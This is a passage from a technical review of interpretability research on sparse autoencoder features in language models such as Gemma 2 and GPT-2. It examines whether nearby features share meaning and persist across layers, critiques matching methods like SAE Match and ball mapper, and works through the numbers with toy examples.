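Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one is. The terms under the root count the blocks in which each feature is active or inactive. Suppose a tea feature and a coffee feature are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and both are active in 40. If they were independent, they would share about 10 blocks, and the formula would give 0 for an overlap of 10. For 40 shared blocks it gives (40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / 90,000, or about 0.33.

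Li and colleagues grouped the features once by co-activation, measured by phi, and once by the cosine similarity of their directions. The two groupings agreed far more than chance, by 954 standard deviations compared with shuffled labels, which suggests that a feature's direction is related to its use. A simple classifier also predicted a feature's co-activation group from its direction, beating the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers.

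The standard deviations show that the agreement is not due to chance, but not how strong it is. With 16,000 features, even a slight tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. Groups of thousands of features are also much coarser than a neighbourhood of ten. A dictionary could keep code features well apart from prose features and still place features for unrelated topics, such as tea and trombones, next to each other.

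An appendix to the published version, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), examines something closer to neighbourhoods in the sense used here. It compares phi coefficients between features and their nearest neighbours, at several ranks, with those between random pairs of features. Features with higher cosine similarity had higher phi coefficients, so neighbours tend to appear in the same texts. The effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. Neighbours at layer 0 therefore have less in common that could persist into later layers, which complicates any claim about all layers.

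The shape of the cloud of directions also changes with depth. Li and colleagues found that the variance of the directions along each of their main axes falls off roughly as a power of the axis's rank. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Under this power law, the variance along the 100th axis is about 11% of the variance along the first at layer 12, and about 33% at layer 0. The directions in the middle of the model are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions. This could rearrange neighbours, as stretching the plane did in the earlier example, but we can't tell from the exponents alone whether it does.

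Li and colleagues also state that features are most strongly clustered in the middle layers. This claim is hard to interpret because they define their measure, clustering entropy, so that a higher value means more clustering, but then describe the middle layers as having reduced values.

Another of their experiments shows that distance can reflect things other than meaning. They searched for analogies among the features, such as one offset leading from Austria to Vienna and also from Switzerland to Bern, and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's states for individual words in an early layer. These states differed mainly by word length, and "Switzerland" is a long word. Removing such distracting directions made the analogies much clearer. If word length affects decoder directions in the same way, two early features may be neighbours partly because their words are equally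 long.

### Related features that lie apart

An informal test posted on an online forum compared the features for 20 pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. On average, their cosine similarity was about the same as that of random pairs. The features were not neighbours on average, as one might expect from related meanings (happy and sad are both emotions), nor did they point in opposite directions.

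The same test searched the dictionaries for the pairs of features with the highest cosine similarity. At layer 10, the closest pair, at 0.92, had one explanation about weather and one about scientific terminology. At layer 20, the closest pair, also at 0.92, had one explanation about research methods and one about program code for threads and user interfaces. Two layer 20 features for the word "the" had a lower similarity, 0.83. These pairs are extremes and may not be typical of neighbours in general. One layer 10 feature appears in three of the ten closest pairs, as a hub would, and some of the explanations may be wrong. Still, these pairs show that a very high cosine similarity does not guarantee related explanations.

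In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give one reason related features can lie apart. Some concepts, such as temperature, years and the days of the week, vary along a curve (called a manifold) in the model's internal space. An SAE can only add up straight directions, so it needs several features to cover a curve. It might use a small fixed set of directions as coordinate axes, all active for every point on the curve, or it might have a separate feature for each stretch.

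Neither solution requires the features to be close together. Coordinate axes can be at right angles, and tiles on different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. For example, if seven day features were evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, Monday and Tuesday would be 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. Monday and Thursday would be 154 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.90, although both are weekdays. In a real dictionary the days probably share a common component, which would raise these cosine similarities.

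Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account of the same research, uses temperature as an example. A feature described as cold weather and its effects is active at one end of the curve, and one described as extreme heat at the other. Pairs of opposites might look much like this if they are two ends of one structure.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to see what SAEs do in practice. The result was between the two solutions, with many partly redundant features covering overlapping stretches of each curve. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

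They then took the three most relevant features each for colours, days and temperature, and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine into the right groups. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths both failed. The two best measures were how often one feature is active when the other is, and the couplings of an Ising model. These couplings, borrowed from physics, estimate the direct dependence between two features after accounting for all the others.

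The test was small, with nine features, and checked only whether related features are close. Templeton and colleagues took features that were close and checked whether they were related. Both findings can be true if a feature's nearest neighbours are mostly related to it but many other related features are elsewhere in the dictionary. Neighbourhood persistence requires only that the nearest neighbours be related.

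However, tiling causes a different problem for comparisons between layers. Suppose the dictionary for layer 12 has features for decades and the dictionary for layer 13 has features for last digits. The neighbourhoods will differ even if the model represents years along the same curve at both layers. A low neighbourhood overlap would then reflect how the two SAEs divided up the curve.

### How Yan and colleagues mapped every layer

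The paper by Yan and colleagues, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, mainly presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a software tool that draws maps of selected features at a chosen layer. The tool uses the 65,000-feature dictionaries from Gemma Scope for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

The tool starts from lists of concepts because 1.7 million features are too many to look through. One list, THINGSplus, has 1,448 concrete objects in 53 categories such as mammals and food. The other, Subjects, has 1,683 academic topics from eight disciplines, which Yan and colleagues compiled with a language model. For each concept, the tool retrieves features through Neuronpedia's explanation search, with a default similarity threshold of 0.5. Only the retrieved features appear on the map, and their decoder directions determine their positions.

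#### Why flat maps distort neighbourhoods

The usual way to draw such a map is UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then places linked points close together on the page and unlinked points apart.

A flat map can only partly preserve the distances between a dictionary's features, because most pairs of features are nearly at right angles and therefore nearly equidistant. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, whereas 2,305 points can be in a space of 2,304 dimensions. As a result, some true neighbours land far apart on the map, and some unrelated features land side by side. Yan and colleagues found that a UMAP view misrepresented the closeness of two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space.

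#### The ball mapper algorithm

To complement UMAP, the tool draws a network with the ball mapper algorithm, which measures distances in the full space. It works as follows:

1. Choose a radius. The tool computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between all pairs of retrieved features and uses the elbow of the distribution, the point where its curve bends sharply.
2. Pick ball centres. Draw a ball of that radius around one feature, then around a feature that no ball covers yet, and continue until every feature is in at least one ball.
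3. Turn each ball into a node of the network.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.
5. If any node contains more than five features, multiply the radius by 0.9 and repeat. Users can change the limit of five.

In a simple example, six features lie in a plane, with apple at 0 degrees, pear at 10, carrot at 25, bread at 40, hammer at 70 and saw at 80. Distance is measured by angle, and each ball has a radius of 20 degrees. The ball around apple contains apple and pear. Carrot is the next uncovered feature, and its ball contains pear, carrot and bread. The ball around hammer contains hammer and saw. The network has three nodes, one for each ball, and an edge joins the apple and carrot nodes because both contain pear.

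If nodes are limited to two features, the carrot node is too large, so the radius shrinks to 18, 16.2 and finally 14.6 degrees. Carrot and bread then each have their own node, and the link between pear and carrot disappears, though no feature has moved. The choice of centres also affects the nodes. With a radius of 20 degrees and the first ball centred on pear instead of apple, one node would contain apple, pear and carrot, and another would contain carrot and bread.

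A ball mapper network is more trustworthy than a UMAP plot in that every feature in a node is within the radius of the node's centre. But features that share a node are not necessarily nearest neighbours. In the carrot node, the feature nearest to pear is carrot, 15 degrees away, but pear's nearest neighbour overall is apple, which is 10 degrees away and outside that node.

### What they saw

Yan and colleagues describe only one case in which a neighbour persists from layer to layer. They report that a query for "fox" consistently retrieved features related to Fox News across the layers, and that "wolf" was the nearest neighbour within the same ball mapper node. Their other examples of local structure concern a single map. At layer 23, for instance, one node contained sugar, honey and bee, which links food to animals, and elsewhere a path of overlapping nodes led from computer science to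 mathematics.

On a larger scale, the same maps changed a great deal. At layer 0, features about food and features about electronic devices were mixed together and widely scattered in both the UMAP and ball mapper views. At layer 25, each category formed a clearer group, and the two groups were further apart. The UMAP plots of the full list of objects showed a dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more integrated arrangement later. The arrangement of the academic topics changed less.

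Yan and colleagues interpret the objects' progression as broad representations becoming specialised and then merging into abstractions. The plots are weak evidence for this because UMAP distorts distances, and the ball mapper view showed many small clusters in the middle layers instead of two large ones. The separation of food from electronics is more credible because it appears in both views.

This separation doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that closeness persists. Bread and toast could be neighbours at every layer while pairs like this move around the map. But if a bread feature is surrounded by radios and cameras at layer 0 and by other foods at layer 25, its neighbourhood has changed. To tell which happened, one would have to list the neighbours of individual food features at both layers, because mixed categories on a map are consistent with either.

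### How much the fox example can support

One of Yan and colleagues' three stated aims is to examine how cosine similarity between features corresponds to similarity in meaning, as a quantitative validation, but their results include no figure for this. They also don't count how many neighbours persist, or at how many layers the fox example holds.

The lack of a count matters because the lists contain 3,131 concepts. Even if only 1% of them kept the same nearest neighbour through the model, there would be about 31 good examples to choose from. The fox example is unlikely to be an accident, since a random neighbour would not be a wolf in layer after layer. But one example cannot show whether most neighbours persist or very few do. That would take a count over randomly chosen concepts and a chance baseline.

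"Nearest" is also hard to interpret. The paper specifies only that wolf is nearest within the same mapper node, and the network contains only retrieved features. With the default limit of five features per node, wolf only had to be closer than three other candidates. The paper doesn't report where wolf ranks among all 65,536 features in the dictionary, and it could rank much lower there. If the retrieved features were a random 2,000 of the 65,536, the nearest of them would on average be only about the 33rd nearest in the whole dictionary.

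The problem is worse because the retrieved features are not a random sample. Fox and wolf presumably come from the list of objects, although the paper mentions them while discussing the academic topics. A Fox News feature would probably have neighbours such as other television channels, journalists and politicians, but these could appear on the map only if their explanations scored above 0.5 against some object on the list. A list full of animals almost guarantees that a wolf feature will be among the candidates.

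Preselecting features by explanation also makes neighbours look more meaningful than they are. Features with vague or unintelligible explanations rarely match a concept, so they drop out, however close they are to the features that remain. *Concept Explorer*, a later tool presented by Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, arranges 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2 solely by the similarity of their explanations. Neighbours on this map are related by construction, so the map can't be used to test whether features with similar directions have related meanings. Yan and colleagues avoid this circularity when they arrange features, but they still use explanations to choose which features to include.

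The radius may also differ between layers. By default it depends on the distances among the features retrieved at that layer, and it then shrinks until the nodes are small enough. Two features that share a node can therefore be close together at one layer and much farther apart at another. Two features could also end up in separate nodes because the radius shrank, as pear and carrot did.

Finally, the procedure does not track features from one layer to the next. It runs a new query at each layer, and the Fox News features it finds count as the same only because their explanations are similar. A dictionary may contain several features related to Fox News, such as one for the channel, another for its presenters and another for the word "Fox", so the feature next to wolf at layer 10 may not correspond to the one next to wolf at layer 20. Measuring neighbourhood persistence would require matching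 features across layers first.

### Fox News, wolves and words

Even if wolf is the nearest neighbour of Fox News at every layer, the pair would still be a strange example of closeness in meaning. Fox News is a television channel, and its name goes back to the film producer William Fox, not to the animal. The word "fox" is what connects the channel with wolves.

The feature may be active on "fox" in every sense. Most of the passages that activate it would mention Fox News, because web text mentions the channel so often, and the explanation would then leave out the animal. Its closeness to wolf would reflect a real relation of meaning that is missing from the explanation. Alternatively, both features may respond to capitalised names that happen to be animals. "Fox" and "Wolf" are both surnames, and a well-known American news presenter is called Wolf Blitzer. The two features would then be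 close mainly because people use both words as names.

Feature pages on Neuronpedia show how hard it is to tell these cases apart, although none of the features comes from the dictionaries Yan and colleagues used. Neuronpedia has three automatic explanations for one feature in the 16,000-feature dictionary at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. Two are about Fox as a media outlet and Fox's news channels, while the third describes the feature as appearing before capitalised words. The feature is active on 0.265% of tokens (about one in 377), far more often than ordinary text mentions Fox News, so it probably responds to other things as well.

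It is also unclear whether wolf features represent a meaning or a spelling. Neuronpedia has two explanations for one at layer 31 of the larger Gemma 2 9B. One is about meaning ("references to wolves and related themes") and the other is about spelling (words containing the letters "wolf"). Another wolf feature on Neuronpedia has the explanation "the word 'Wolf' regardless of context". It makes continuations such as "enstein", "sburg" and "owitz" more likely, as in the video game Wolfenstein, the German city Wolfsburg and the American politician Wolfowitz. It also promotes "pack" and "Fenrir", the wolf of Norse myth, so it isn't purely about spelling.

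Features tied to particular words could stay close across layers without any lasting organisation by meaning, because the residual stream can carry a word's vector forward. An example with different words would be more convincing evidence of such organisation, such as a feature for foxes that stays next to one for badgers in passages that name neither animal.

Yan and colleagues say the persistence they saw is consistent with earlier observations, and cite the paper that introduced SAE Match. But SAE Match matches individual features, so its results are about whether features persist, not whether neighbours stay together.

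## Matching features between layers by their weights

SAE Match, the method that Yan and colleagues cite, is based on the assumption that two dictionaries contain nearly the same features in a different order. It searches for the reordering that makes the dictionaries most alike. It compares only the weights of the two SAEs, so it needs no text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tested it in *Mechanistic Permutability*, mainly on the 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Later work has changed how researchers choose matches and tested whether removing a matched feature affects its counterpart.

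### One partner for each feature

In its simplest form, SAE Match looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between decoder directions:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert d_i - d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in one layer and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the other. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve without trying every pairing. When all directions have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the best pairing is the one with the highest total cosine similarity.

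Maximizing the total cosine similarity can leave some features without their closest match. Suppose layer 10 has a tea feature at 0 degrees and a coffee feature at 20, while layer 11 has a hot drinks feature at 15 degrees and a kettles feature at 50. Tea and coffee are both closest to hot drinks, but only one of them can be matched with it. Pairing coffee with hot drinks and tea with kettles gives a total of about 1.64. Pairing tea with hot drinks and coffee with kettles gives about 1.83, so SAE Match chooses this pairing, even though coffee is 30 degrees from kettles and only 5 from hot drinks.

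One-to-one matching pairs every feature, even one with no real counterpart in the other layer. Balagansky and colleagues sorted the pairs for layers 19 and 20 by distance and found that the closest pairs were similar in meaning, while the most distant included features for which the method had found nothing similar. They acknowledge that one-to-one matching doesn't suit every feature.

The main experiments compare features by their encoder weights and biases and their decoder directions. Using the decoder alone worked about as well, but using the encoder alone worked much worse. The decoder-only result is convenient for studying neighbourhoods, which depend on decoder directions.

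### Folding thresholds into the weights

The residual stream's states tend to grow longer with depth as each layer adds its output. Because decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, the activations have to grow, and in a JumpReLU SAE the thresholds grow with them. Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold follows the length of the states, so they "fold" the thresholds into the weights before matching.

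For a feature with threshold $\theta$, folding divides the encoder weights and bias by $\theta$, multiplies the decoder direction $d$ by $\theta$, and sets the threshold to 1. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a feature with a threshold of 5 and an activation of 15 adds $15d$ to the reconstruction. After folding, its activation is 3 and its decoder vector is $5d$, so it still adds $15d$. The folded vector is what the feature adds when it is only just active, so its length reflects the scale of the states at that layer.

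The squared distance between two folded vectors is

$$\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta'_j d'_j \rVert^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j'^2 - 2\,\theta_i\,\theta'_j \cos(d_i, d'_j).$$

Every one-to-one pairing uses each feature once, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total for every pairing. Only the last term affects which pairing is best, so folding amounts to weighting each cosine similarity by the product of the two thresholds. Doubling every threshold in the second layer would double all these products and leave the best pairing unchanged, so growth from layer to layer cannot by itself alter a pairing based on decoder directions. Folding can change the pairing only because thresholds differ within a layer, which gives features with high thresholds more influence.

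The growth of the states between layers does matter when a researcher feeds one layer's activations into the next layer's decoder. Suppose the states double in length and a feature's threshold rises from 5 to 10. An activation of 15 is three times the old threshold, so with folded weights the next decoder produces a vector of length 30, three times the new threshold. Without folding, the vector would have length 15, half the length required to match the larger states.

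The experiments partly support this analysis. Balagansky and colleagues found that folding improved the matches, in similarity of meaning and in how often paired features were active together. Laptev and colleagues, two of whom also wrote SAE Match, later compared the variants on layers 14 and 15. They found that folding had almost no effect on which features were paired unless the comparison included encoder biases, but it helped with the scale of the activations.

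### Comparing the descriptions of matched features

To check whether matched features have the same meaning, Balagansky and colleagues gave pairs of feature explanations from Neuronpedia to the language model GPT-4o mini, which labelled each pair SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT. Each experiment used about 1,600 labels, covering 100 feature paths over 16 layers, where a path is a chain of matches from one layer to the next.

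The model's instructions set a fairly low bar for SAME. In their examples, "words related to data labeling and classification" is rated SAME when paired with a description of labels and identifiers in structured formats, and MAYBE when paired with one about scientific observation and measurement. A feature paired with one that closely resembles its true counterpart could easily be rated SAME.

Even by this standard, the share of SAME pairs was close to zero up to about layer 10 and rose after that. Paired features in the early layers were still active together more often than one would expect from this result, so the matches there had some value.

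Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame unequal sparsity. On an average token, the layer 2 dictionary has 141 active features, compared with 59 for layer 3 and 125 for layer 4. More than half of the features active at layer 2 therefore cannot have an active partner of their own at layer 3. When the researchers chose dictionaries with more even sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's states noticeably better.

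This explanation covers only part of the problem. There were almost no SAME pairs from layer 5 to layer 10, even though the number of active features there stays between 68 and 77 and changes by at most 4 from one layer to the next. Balagansky and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of descriptions with the more even dictionaries. They also suggest that early features may each respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions unreliable. The features could then persist even though their descriptions disagreed.

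They then tested how long a feature keeps its meaning by matching features from layers 10, 12 and 20 with those in every later layer. Similarity of meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. The model's last layer is 25, so features from layer 20 cannot be followed any further than that. For features from layers 10 and 12, the result means that the meaning of their matches has drifted considerably well before the end of the model.

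Features in layers that are far apart can be matched directly or by chaining the matches between adjacent layers. For example, if feature 7 at layer 10 matches feature 40 at layer 11, and feature 40 matches feature 12 at layer 12, then chaining pairs feature 7 with feature 12. Chained matches worked adequately over short distances, especially late in the model, but diverged from the direct matches over longer distances.

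Features tied to single words may account for many of the best matches. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared explanations for matched features in layers 5 and 6. Explanation similarity averaged 0.682 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 0.157 for the pairs with the least similar, so features that are close in direction across layers also tend to be close in meaning. But the strongest pairs were overwhelmingly features for single tokens in names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". As with Fox News and wolf, the residual stream may simply be carrying a word forward.

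### Replacing a layer with matched features

Another test checks whether matched features can stand in for the model's own computation. Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer as follows:

1. Compute the feature activations at layer $t$.
2. Give each activation to the matched feature at layer $t+1$.
3. Decode the result with the dictionary for layer $t+1$, and let the model continue from that state.

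After layer 10, this raised the model's prediction error only slightly on ordinary web text, although the error grew at the last layer on program code. The increase was larger in the earlier layers.

The small loss is weak evidence that features persist, because a baseline without matching did at least as well. For this baseline, Balagansky and colleagues used the SAE's reconstruction of layer $t$ directly as the state for layer $t+1$. Matching did worse than the baseline in the early layers and only equalled it in the later ones. The result shows that one late layer changes the state rather little and that matching does not add much error, but it does not show that matching pairs each feature with its own counterpart.

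Matching a feature to a neighbour of its correct match would also hardly affect the test. If a matching method wrongly replaced tea with coffee at activation 5 in the toy dictionary from the first section, the reconstruction would be (4, 3, 0) instead of (3, 4, 0), a squared error of 8% of the squared length. Replacing tea with invoice would give a squared error of 200%. Layer replacement can therefore succeed when features are matched to roughly the right region, even if many individual pairs are wrong.

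### Tracing a feature to its source

Laptev and colleagues dropped the rule that each feature can have only one partner. They matched each feature with the feature in the other dictionary that had the highest cosine similarity to it, so features for tea and coffee could both match a feature for hot drinks. On layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, this simpler rule predicted the next layer's states better than one-to-one matching did.

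They also match backwards, to find out where a feature came from. For a feature in the residual stream after layer $L$, they find its closest match in three other places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention part, and the output of its MLP. Because the Gemma Scope attention dictionaries have the wrong width for this, they trained their own. They interpret the similarities like this:

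| Similarity to previous residual stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by cosine similarity |

Whether a similarity counts as high depends on the layer. Laptev and colleagues traced a particle-physics feature at layer 24 back to the start of the model. The matching feature at layer 7 had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 to a feature about dark matter, the closest one in the previous residual stream. They regard the layer 7 feature as processed rather than new, although elsewhere they end a path when the similarity falls below 0.5.

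To see whether these origins correspond to what happens when the model runs, they took 250 samples from each of four datasets, covering general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For each feature active on five tokens per sample, they recorded which of its three matches were also active. A feature counts as coming from the residual stream, for instance, if only its match there was active.

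The origins changed with depth in roughly three stages:

- In layers 0–5, the pattern was unsettled. Many features either had no active match or had one only in the previous residual stream.
- In layers 6–15, the proportions were fairly stable.
- In layers 16–25, more features came from the residual stream alone. The share coming from the MLP alone peaked at about layer 18 and then fell, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features.

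Llama-3.1-8B had a similar three-stage pattern, with boundaries after layers 8 and 16, although attention played a larger part. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention dictionaries for Gemma were poorly trained.

This agrees with SAE Match that features persist better late in the model, but it also shows that cosine similarity leaves much unexplained. Across all layers of Gemma, the most common result was that none of the three matches was active, which Laptev and colleagues attribute to sporadic activations or matching errors. A feature's origin could also differ from one token to another.

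### Removing the matched feature

Two features can be active together without one causing the other. Laptev and colleagues therefore removed a feature's matched predecessor and checked whether the feature switched off. They tested about 13,000 cases at layers 6, 12 and 18, using five random tokens from each of 35 web texts and up to 25 active features per token. To remove a predecessor, they subtracted its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the model's state at that token. They then ran the model forward and measured how much the later feature's activation fell.

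They compared four ways of choosing which features to remove: the closest feature by cosine similarity, the partner found by one-to-one matching, all five of the closest features, and one of those five at random. The success rate counts only cases in which the chosen predecessor was active before removal.

Removing a random one of the five features was much less successful than removing the closest. The gap between the closest feature and the other four is even larger than this suggests, because a random choice picks the closest one time in five. Where the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output, removing all five worked about as well as removing only the closest, so the other four contributed little.

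Features with similar directions are therefore not interchangeable. The other four candidates are among the nearest directions in the whole dictionary, and some are probably neighbours of the closest candidate, but removing one of them does not have the same effect as removing the closest. Geometry may explain part of the difference. If the later feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same, removing a predecessor with activation 10 and cosine similarity 0.9 lowers the later feature's input by 9, while removing one with the same activation and a similarity of 0.4 lowers it by 4. The experiment does not separate this effect from a difference in what the features do.

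When a feature had active matching predecessors in both the residual stream and a layer's output, it usually switched off only after all of them were removed. In many other cases, the feature stayed active even with no active match left, so it must also have had causes that the method misses.

Laptev and colleagues also used the traced paths to steer the model's output. They started with ten features about physics and weakened matched features in several layers while the model completed a sentence about problems in theoretical physics. This worked better than changing only the original ten at suppressing the topic while keeping the text coherent. Strengthening a topic across several layers also worked but tended to make the text less coherent.

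### Same direction, different function

In theory, two features from different SAEs can have the same direction and never be active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that this is possible even when both SAEs reconstruct every state perfectly. For example, each SAE might have one feature for tea in recipes and another for tea in novels, all four with the same direction. The recipe feature in one SAE and the novel feature in the other would then have a cosine similarity of 1 but no activations in common. If one SAE instead had a single feature for tea, that feature would match the other's recipe feature by direction, but the recipe feature would stay off in novels.

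Conversely, two features can have exactly the same activations but directions at right angles, for instance if the two halves of a state always occur together. These are extreme cases, and the proof does not establish how common they are in trained dictionaries.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how much a real model departs from the ideal. They looked in Pythia-160M for triples of features, with one from the residual stream after layer 7, one from the MLP output of layer 8, and one from the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP feature wherever it and the layer 7 feature were both active, and counted the effect as strong if the third feature's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

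Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88% of these, the later feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to both of the others, so a researcher looking for close matches would have missed the connection. In 62%, both similarities were below 0.4.

Among triples in which the MLP feature and the later feature had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. A close match therefore usually indicates a real connection, although most real connections are between features that do not match closely.

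For layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 most promising triples. About 54% of the strong effects had both similarities below 0.7, and 19% had both below 0.4, so cosine similarity did better there than in Pythia. The experiment removes only MLP features, so it cannot count features that the residual stream carries through the layer without the MLP, and its figures therefore don't show that most features fail to persist. The results mainly limit what cosine similarity can reveal about features that a layer creates or changes.

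### Better matches and longer distances

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compared both kinds of weight matching with their own method. They represent each feature by the model's states, in one common layer, at the tokens that activate the feature most strongly. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. A language model then described the two features in each of 100 matched pairs and judged whether the descriptions were similar. The table gives the share of pairs that it judged similar.

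| Model and dictionaries | Layers | Cao and colleagues' method | Highest cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% | 8% |

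A separate group replicated these results in GPT-2. Between adjacent layers, more than half of the features had a match with a similar description, and matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity again worked better than one-to-one matching. The two methods may differ less when both dictionaries are trained on the same layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features for dictionaries trained from different seeds.

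Every method found far fewer similar pairs between layers that were further apart. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, only about a fifth of the features had a match with a similar description. That distance is half the depth of this 12-layer model, so the result fits reasonably well with the gradual decline in Gemma 2.

The low scores for weight matching on Gemma are consistent with the earlier results of Balagansky and colleagues, because the Gemma dictionaries describe MLP outputs. An MLP output contains only what one layer adds, and nothing carries its directions over to the next layer's output. The large lead of Cao and colleagues' method is also partly due to the evaluation. The language model wrote its descriptions from the tokens that activate each feature, and their method uses the same kind of information to choose matches.

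Cao and colleagues also tested chained matches. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, 8% of pairs found by chaining the highest-cosine matches were similar, compared with 20% of pairs matched directly. Accumulated errors could explain the lower figure. If each of the six steps kept the meaning in 66% of cases, as the step from layer 5 to layer 6 did, and lost meanings never returned, about 8% of pairs would still be similar. Paths traced through 25 layers may therefore be unreliable, even when every step looks plausible.

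Their results also confirm that replacing features with the matched ones is a weak test of match quality. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the model's prediction error after the replacement ranged only from 3.774 to 3.785 across all methods, including one whose matches were similar in just 9% of cases.

How well features match also depends on the kind of model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that only 2–3% of features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, matched a feature in the adjacent layer.

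### What happens to the neighbours

All these studies follow features singly, so none of them measures neighbourhood persistence directly.

The path traced by Laptev and colleagues stays within particle physics, but its specific subject changes between layers. Its feature at layer 11 concerns W and Z bosons, the one at layer 12 quark interactions, and the one at layer 17 gauge bosons. The path may be moving among several related features, in which case the group persists better than any single member. It could also be following one feature whose automatic descriptions vary. Listing the nearest neighbours at each step would help to distinguish these possibilities.

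Another of their paths changes topic. It matches a layer 12 feature described as mentions of London to features about fashion in the first half of the model. Earlier work had found that strongly activating this London feature made the model write about fashion shows and art exhibitions, so the path seems to reveal a real association that the description omits. But the feature's neighbours may well have changed from clothes to cities along the path.

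The choice of matching rule can change the measured neighbourhood overlap between the same two dictionaries. In the earlier example, tea and coffee are nearest neighbours at layer 10. If each is matched with its closest feature in the other layer, both match hot drinks, and because a shared match doesn't count, the overlap for tea with k = 1 is 0. One-to-one matching pairs tea with hot drinks and coffee with kettles, so the overlap is 1 if kettles is the nearest neighbour of hot drinks.

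Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, address the relations between features directly. Their team includes Balagansky and Gavrilov, and they point out that ordinary one-to-one matching ignores relations within each dictionary, although "clusters should map to clusters". They propose choosing the pairing that maximises

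$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i \cdot d_j)\,(d'_{\pi(i)} \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}).$$

The products are large when two features that are close in one dictionary have partners that are close in the other. The formula never compares directions across the two dictionaries, so it would give the right pairs even if every feature had rotated by 90 degrees, as in the earlier example where matching by direction failed.

Kurochkin and colleagues used this method only in a small synthetic experiment with dictionaries of 256 features. On real layers, it could recover groups of features that have moved together. But it would give a biased measure of neighbourhood persistence, because it searches for the pairing that keeps neighbours together. Even two unrelated dictionaries would have some overlap after such a search, so the overlap between real layers would have to be compared with that overlap instead of with the level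 expected from random matches.

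## Features that fire together in successive layers

Matching features by when they are active, or fire, avoids this bias. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the activations of all 24,576 features in each of its 12 dictionaries. They then compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about 6.6 billion pairs.

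### Four measures of firing together

Suppose a layer 4 feature for drinks and a layer 5 feature for tea have these activations on eight tokens:

| | tea | chai | coffee | cocoa | kettle | and | on | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, layer 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea, layer 5 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two rows rise and fall together. With $u$ for the earlier feature's activations, $d$ for the later one's, and bars for their averages, it is

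$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(d_t - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2 \, \sum_t (d_t - \bar d)^2}}.$$

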